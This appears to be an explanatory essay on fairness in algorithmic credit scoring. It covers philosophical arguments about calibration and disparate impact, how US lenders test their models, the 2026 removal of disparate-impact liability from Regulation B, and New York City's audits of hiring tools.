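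This objection would apply even to a lender that could foresee every default. In the example, such a lender would refuse 130 Black applicants and 90 white ones. Eidelson adds that imperfect predictions usually make matters worse, because disadvantaged people who would do well often look less promising than others who would do equally well. Black applicants are 49% of the people who would repay Ruth's lender, but only 25% of those it approves.

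Eidelson's argument, unlike Hellman's, does not depend on how Ruth's family lost its chance to build wealth. The pattern would do the same harm if it had arisen innocently. He also does not claim that the lender wrongs Ruth personally. In his view, lending to her would be valuable because it would help to change the pattern. He accepts that lending to Tom, who is just as poor, would not have this value. He thinks laws against discrimination exist largely to change such patterns, so he regrets the emphasis on "algorithmic fairness."

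Eidelson's argument also depends on whether more lending would help. He considers a bank that could relax its mortgage criteria to reach more Black applicants, many of whom would then lose their homes. If that made the pattern worse, his argument would support the stricter criteria. If Ruth's lender approved all 800 Black applicants without savings, 680 would repay and 120 would default. As a group, they would lose more than they gained if a default harmed a family more than about 5.7 times as much as a repaid loan helped one. A regulator might be able to estimate that ratio from borrowers' later lives, but the lender's scores don't measure it.

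### Reliable people who cannot show it

Of the 800 Black applicants the lender refuses, 680 would have repaid, but they have no way to prove it. The philosopher David Gray Grant calls this problem "evidentiary unfairness". As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so reliable people among them struggle to distinguish themselves from the rest of their group. In the example, the lender refuses 78% of the Black applicants who would repay, compared with 37% of the white applicants who would.

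A defender of calibration could reply that this is only infra-marginality, as in Hedden's rooms. Tom can't prove that he is reliable either, so everyone without savings seems to have the same complaint. But people were assigned to Hedden's rooms at random, whereas housing discrimination put many of the Black applicants in a position where they can't show that they are reliable.

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) take this history into account. They hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They call their approach "situated" because it depends on the society in which the model is used. They think Hedden's predictor involves no injustice, since its errors come from an innocent statistical artefact and nothing is at stake.

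Ruth's lender uses a model that is calibrated but performs worse for Black applicants. Suppose the lender compares one borrower who would default with one who would repay, picks the defaulter by score, and guesses if the scores tie. It would be right 65% of the time among white applicants and 57% of the time among Black applicants. The rate is lower for Black applicants because four-fifths of them have the same score. But Lazar and Stone object only to underperformance that someone could avoid, so the model does not violate their principle if the lender has no way to learn more.

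Suppose the lender could cheaply obtain rent records that divide the people without savings, in both groups, into equal halves with default risks of 5% and 25%. It could then approve 400 more Black applicants and 200 more white ones, all at a profit. Using all the information it already has would not excuse the lender from collecting these records. Lazar and Stone add that the injustice is worse when the organisation relying on the model is more powerful, so a national bank would have less excuse than a small credit union.

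Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution*, argue more broadly that relying on algorithms against a background of structural injustice is procedurally unjust if the algorithms operate unchecked. They too want decision makers to gather more information where appropriate. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) argues that unequal accuracy could amount to discrimination under EU law, but that the right remedy depends on the source of the inequality. Giving a minority's records more weight can help if a model fits that group badly. It would not help Ruth, because her lender's model already fits but lacks information.

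Lazar and Stone want to keep this kind of justice separate from the justice of decisions. A lender usually justifies a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, and this justification would be circular if the lender had adjusted the prediction to get the decision it wanted. Loi and colleagues object that the principle is too coarse to explain why the cameras seem fairer than the crime predictions, since police use both in the same unjust society.

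### Metrics that preserve existing differences

In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell sort fairness metrics by how they treat existing inequality. They call a metric "bias preserving" if a program that perfectly reproduced the recorded outcomes would always satisfy it, and "bias transforming" if such a program can fail it.

Sufficiency is bias preserving by this definition. If a program predicted perfectly, everyone it marked as a future defaulter would default, and nobody else would, in both groups. Separation is bias preserving too, since the program would make no errors in either group. Independence is not, because the program would mark 13% of Ruth's Black fellow applicants and 9% of the white ones. A program that predicted the records perfectly would therefore satisfy both of the criteria that ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing over, however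 unequal the records were.

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU non-discrimination law aims at substantive equality, meaning equality in people's real circumstances as well as in the rules applied to them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems* summarises their view that the usual ways of measuring fairness clash with that law's aims.

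Using the word "bias" assumes part of what is in dispute. If the records are wrong, a metric that relies on them does preserve a bias. But Ruth's records are accurate, and Corbett-Davies and Goel would say that sufficiency preserves a true account of who is likely to default. The classification is still useful because it shows that a lender can't cite sufficiency as evidence that it is doing anything about past discrimination.

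This doesn't mean that the lender should satisfy independence instead. To approve 60% of each group, it could hold a lottery to choose 400 of the 800 Black applicants without savings. The same number would have qualified in a just society, but they would not be the same people, and Ruth might not be chosen. The lender would give up $20,000, half its profit. It would also refuse Tom at a risk that it accepted in Black applicants, which would be disparate treatment even though the aim was to correct an injustice.

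Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) conclude in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that the justice of the causes of group differences can't by itself determine whether a score should satisfy independence. They give two counterexamples to the view that it should do so exactly when unjust disparities or measurement errors cause the differences. Eidelson's mortgage example also supports their conclusion, since equal approval rates might leave the disadvantaged group worse off even though the cause of the disparity was unjust.

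### Judging more than the decision

Everyone so far has asked what Ruth's lender should do with her application. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that this focus on a single decision is too narrow. He distinguishes "formal" fairness, which considers a decision in isolation, from "substantive" fairness, which also considers the social conditions behind the decision and the harm it leads to. In an earlier paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, Green and Hu said that concluding fairness is impossible because statistics conflict was "mistaking the map for the territory".

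In Ruth's case, this means asking why so few Black families have savings and why a refusal does so much damage. A government might help people buy homes if their grandparents were denied mortgages, or guarantee small loans so that a missed payment didn't ruin anyone. These reforms could help Ruth without anyone having to choose between sufficiency and separation.

Di Bello and Gong, in *Informational Richness and its Impact on Algorithmic Fairness*, describe Green's approach as the more radical response to the impossibility theorems. Their simulations give some support to his doubts about formal criteria. They found that violating a criterion may hurt the group with the higher default rate or the group with the lower one, and either could be the disadvantaged group. Failing a criterion is therefore not a reliable sign that a score hurts the group already disadvantaged in a society.

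An obvious objection is that the lender has to accept or refuse Ruth today and can't rebuild the housing market first. Lazar and Stone add that engineers who adjust predictions to fit their own idea of a just society may bypass the democratic process. Their objection is a good one against lenders who would carry out Green's programme themselves, but weaker against Green, whose reforms are mostly a matter for governments. Corbett-Davies and Goel also look to policy for a remedy, but they would judge the algorithm fair in the meantime, whereas Green counts the lack of a remedy against using it.

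Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, criticised the tests themselves in a 2022 lecture, *The Limits of the Quantitative Approach to Discrimination*. He argued that people mainly use quantitative methods to justify the status quo. Researchers usually start by assuming there is no discrimination and leave critics to prove otherwise. They also tend to study one decision at one moment, which hides small disadvantages that build up over time. Suppose five institutions in turn each leave Black families with 4% less than they would otherwise have had. An auditor who ignored gaps below 5% would clear all five, although the families would end up with 18% less.

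An audit of Ruth's lender would also miss the housing discrimination. The auditor would compare Black and white applicants with equal savings, find equal default rates and equal treatment, and report no evidence of discrimination. The report would be true, but a reader could easily take it to mean that discrimination had nothing to do with why Ruth was refused.

However, statistics have also exposed unequal treatment that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, as in the studies of the hospital score and of names on CVs. The burden of proof also doesn't have to fall on the critic. A regulator could presume that a lender is discriminating if it refuses twice as many Black applicants as white ones, and require the lender to prove that it has no cheap way to tell Ruth apart from the people who will default.

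## What US lenders and regulators accept as proof

US law already divides the burden of proof in roughly this way. When someone accuses a lender of disparate impact, the argument has three steps:

1. The accuser points to a specific practice, such as a score and its cut-off, and shows that it produces a statistically significant disparity between groups.
2. The lender has to show that the practice is necessary for a legitimate purpose.
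3. If the lender succeeds, the accuser can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose about as well with less disparity.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that creditworthiness is the only justification courts have accepted at the second step. A federal court held in 1997 that a lender's practice must have "a manifest relationship to the creditworthiness of the applicant".

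Calibration is a defence at the second step. The bank that scored people by postcode approves 80% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, so an accuser would easily pass the first step. The bank could answer that the people it refuses are riskier than those it approves, whatever their race, so postcodes do measure creditworthiness. But the accuser could produce the score based on payment records, which approves nearly three times as many Black applicants and makes the bank more money. The bank would then lose, because calibration justifies the disparity only as long as nobody has found a better score.

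Calibration doesn't justify every use of a score either. If a bank breaks even at a 10% risk of default but refuses everyone above 5%, it can't defend that cut-off by pointing out that its risk estimates are correct.

### How lenders test their own models

Emily Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors for *The Fair Lending Model*, a study of how American lenders apply fair lending law to their own models. The sample leaves out smaller lenders and state regulators, and some interviewees may have described their employers too favorably. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the fair lending laws said it had a team responsible for complying with them. These teams usually start by reviewing a model's inputs. Some sort the inputs into green, yellow and red lists and ban those on the red list. Models that decide who gets a loan, or at what price,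 then go through a disparate-impact review.

The usual test is the adverse impact ratio, which divides the approval rate of a protected group by the approval rate of a reference group, such as white applicants. Some lenders also calculate the difference between the two approval rates, or the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all scores. The postcode bank's two possible scores give these results:

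| | Postcode score | Payment-record score |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Difference in approval rates | 60 points | 24 points |
| Standardised difference in scores | 1.2 | 0.5 |

US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination in hiring. Both scores produce ratios below 0.8, although a lender using the second would refuse nobody with a clean payment record. Coots and colleagues point out that a low ratio may only reflect differences in creditworthiness, so it proves little by itself. A high ratio also proves little, since a lender could get a ratio of 1 by approving 500 people at random from each group.

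Regulators never prescribed a method or a threshold for these tests. One engineer said there was no "right or wrong" answer as long as the method was reasonable. A lawyer at another firm said the firm often skipped the statistics if a model used only ordinary credit data, partly because nobody was sure what changes would follow from the results. Most testing covers only race and sex, although the law also protects people on other grounds, such as age.

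### When matching past default rates counts as a justification

One lawyer in *The Fair Lending Model* described a different test, in which the lawyer's institution compares each group's past default rates with the new model's predictions. If the model would not widen the historical gap between groups, the institution considers it to have "low fair lending risk" and regards any disparity in its decisions as justified.

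This test has some merit because it would catch a model that exaggerated one group's risk. An adverse impact ratio can't distinguish such a model from one that reflects a real difference. For example, the test could have revealed that the online lender's score overstated women's risk. It also addresses creditworthiness, which is what courts ask about.

But it is much weaker than a test of calibration within groups, because it compares only averages. In the postcode example, 10.4% of white applicants and 17.6% of Black applicants default. The postcode score and the payment-record score both have these group averages, so both pass. A score that gave every member of a group the group's average would also pass. Any score that is calibrated within groups passes, and most competently built models will come close to passing.

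Historical default rates may also mislead lenders about who can repay. In the Hill and Valley example, the borrowers were identical, but expensive loans raised the default rate in Valley to 9%, compared with 6% in Hill. A model that predicted those rates would match history perfectly. The lender could then use defaults caused by the high prices to justify refusing more people from Valley.

Past refusals can reverse the direction of the error, as they did at the bank whose officers had approved only the safer half of its Valley applicants with a certain score. The bank's test would flag a model that correctly estimated the risk of all those applicants, approved or refused, at 15%, and would pass a model that estimated it at 5%.

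Even with perfect records, the test measures only whether a model is worse than past practice. A lender that has always scored people by postcode can go on doing so, and its next set of defaults will confirm its predictions. If the review ends there, nobody takes the third step of looking for a better model. The institution evidently doesn't always stop there, because the same lawyer said it searched for alternatives and documented the searches.

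An engineer at another lender gave a similar justification for using FICO scores, a common brand of credit score. The engineer said that Black people might have lower scores on average, but lenders had also observed more defaults among them. This suggests the scores contain real information about default risk, but it doesn't show that a lender needs a particular cut-off or that no other model would do as well.

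### Why equally good models can differ in their effects

Lenders call a model that performs about as well with less disparity a "less discriminatory algorithm". Such models can exist because a lender's data rarely determine a single best way to rank applicants, especially near the cut-off. Suppose a lender has 2,000 applicants and enough money for 1,100 loans:

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Risk of default |
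|---|---|---|---|
| Long credit history, rent paid on time | 500 | 300 | 5% |
| Long credit history, rent sometimes late | 250 | 50 | 15% |
| Short credit history, rent paid on time | 80 | 220 | 17% |
| Short credit history, rent sometimes late | 170 | 430 | 35% |

The first 800 loans go to the people in the top row. The other 300 can go to the second row or the third, depending on whether the model gives more weight to credit history or to rent:

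| | More weight on credit history | More weight on rent |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 75% | 58% |
| Black applicants approved | 35% | 52% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Expected defaults | 85 | 91 |
| Correct decisions | 63.8% | 63.2% |

(A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who repays or refuses someone who would have defaulted.)

The second model nearly doubles the adverse impact ratio but adds six defaults. If the lender's past records contained only 300 people of each kind, a two-point difference in their default rates could easily be chance, and two competent data scientists might rank the rows in opposite orders. Within each row, Black and white applicants pose the same risk, so both models satisfy sufficiency. Their average predictions are also within half a point of each group's actual default rate, so both would pass the test against history.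 A lender relying on these two tests would have no reason to look beyond the first model it built.

The second model approves 170 fewer white applicants and, if the estimates are right, the people it refuses in the second row are slightly safer than those it approves in the third. A refused white applicant could complain that the lender chose the model for its racial effect. The lender could reply that the model ignores race and treats people with the same records alike, whereas Benger and Ligett's lotteries gave people at equal risk different chances because of their group.

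### How hard lenders look

Most of the lenders described in *The Fair Lending Model* search by "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one input at a time, retrain the model and see whether the disparity shrinks. This would work in the example, because a model without credit history would have to rely on rent. It works less well when a model has hundreds of overlapping inputs, since the others can make up for the missing one. One engineer called it "an old school method" that no longer works. A few firms instead train thousands of models and choose the one with the least disparity among those whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. A lender that does this should check the chosen model on new applicants, because its good result may be partly due to luck when it was picked from thousands.

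How much performance a lender is willing to lose matters as much as the method. The rent-based model's share of correct decisions is within 1% of the first model's, so a firm with a 1% tolerance would have to consider it. But a former regulator described several companies that accepted no loss of performance, and they would keep the first model. One vendor knew modelers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49 on a common measure of performance because the original scored 0.50. The same vendor pointed out that lenders often let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% as it ages before they retrain it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. That is a good question, though a lender might answer that it values the lost accuracy but tolerates the decline because retraining is expensive.

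Fear of disparate treatment also limits the search. Some firms keep data on race from their model builders, and some lenders also keep the results of bias tests from them. An engineer said that builders might learn that they had to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Another lender gives its builders an automatic tool that estimates bias, but limits how often they can use it. The lender's lawyer worried that someone who ran the tool 150 times could work out the applicants' demographics. Other firms use data on race only to compare finished models, which their lawyers have approved.

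The business makes the final decision, and an executive can reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk. The fair lending team then often writes a memo for the regulator that describes the model, its performance, the tests, any alternatives found and the reasons for not using them. A careful memo could be good evidence that no reasonable alternative exists, but it could also describe a search that was unlikely to find one. One engineer said that many institutions want "a credible performance" of searching, because they mainly care about satisfying the regulator.

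Regulators strongly influenced this work. Financial regulators can examine a lender that nobody has accused of anything, whereas the agency that enforces US employment law mostly waits for complaints. Lawyers and engineers said they worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. One vendor said lenders test "because they're afraid of regulation".

### What changed in 2026

Much of that pressure is now gone. In April 2025 the White House ordered agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allowed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had already said it would end bias examinations that relied solely on statistics, according to *The Fair Lending Model*. In April 2026 it removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its main rule under the Act, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments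 to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change.

The same Bureau rule that removed a way to challenge unequal results also makes it harder to accuse a lender of discouraging applicants. It restricts credit programmes that for-profit lenders design for disadvantaged groups, which limits what lenders can do voluntarily about unequal results.

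The Bureau bases its argument on the wording of the Act. In a passage quoted in Bankers Compliance's *Disparate Impact Final Rule*, it says that earlier interpretations relied on the Act's legislative history and never considered whether the text allowed disparate-impact claims. *The Fair Lending Model* argues that a change in the Bureau's rule doesn't alter the Act, which courts have consistently found to prohibit disparate impact. According to the Consumer Finance Monitor, the Supreme Court may well side with the Bureau, because the Act lacks the language that usually supports such claims.

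Two lawsuits challenge the rule, which remains in force while they continue. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington on 27 May, but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments in that case will continue until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer reports that it challenges all three changes.

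Lenders can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so Mondaq advises them to keep testing for it. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, so the change matters most for other credit, such as the online lender's personal loans. But federal regulators are now less likely to bring disparate-impact cases. *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing such claims.

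If the Bureau is right about the Act, federal credit law no longer requires a lender that makes personal loans to justify a disparity in its lending, so the lender doesn't need calibration as a defence. An accuser would have to prove disparate treatment, for example by showing that the lender chose postcodes as a stand-in for race. The postcode bank's scores and defaults can't show that, since they would be the same if its analyst had chosen postcodes out of laziness. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, similarly argues that AI models discriminate mainly through apparently neutral data, so disparate-impact analysis is often the only way to detect the discrimination. It wants Congress to write disparate-impact doctrine into law.

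Guidance for bank examiners has changed too. In April the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. The replacement covers models in general, but not generative AI or AI agents. In November the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. This framework mentions credit decisions, but the OCC (2026) explains in a footnote that the framework applies more to generative AI and agents, while the April guidance covers other models. An ordinary credit score therefore falls mainly under the April guidance.

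Better Markets criticised the November framework for leaving banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the framework also ignores the risk that a model will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, in the group's view. Better Markets wants lenders to explain every refusal made with AI and to have independent auditors check their models. An explanation would help an applicant correct a mistake in her file. It would help less against the postcode bank, which could truthfully tell 400 Black applicants with clean records that it had refused them because of where they lived. Those applicants would still need someone to show that payment records worked better than postcodes.

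The framework is also less binding than a rule. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. The people interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* had complained for years about vague expectations, and some had used the vagueness to justify doing the minimum, but they had at least believed that an examiner would ask what they had done.

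### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 relies on public disclosure instead. Since July 2023, employers who use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants have had to get the tool independently audited every year. The auditor calculates the share of people the tool selects from each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each share by the highest one. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

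This covers only the first step of the disparate-impact argument. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to justify a low one or look for an alternative. The audit also doesn't require data on how well anyone did the job, and it can't test sufficiency without that data. An employer choosing between two tools like the lender's two models could comply by publishing a ratio of 0.47 and never learn that 0.90 was possible.

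For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether their tools fall under it. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because the tools treated groups fairly evenly, or because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

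In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Applicants screened out by a tool have little way of knowing whether they have grounds to complain.
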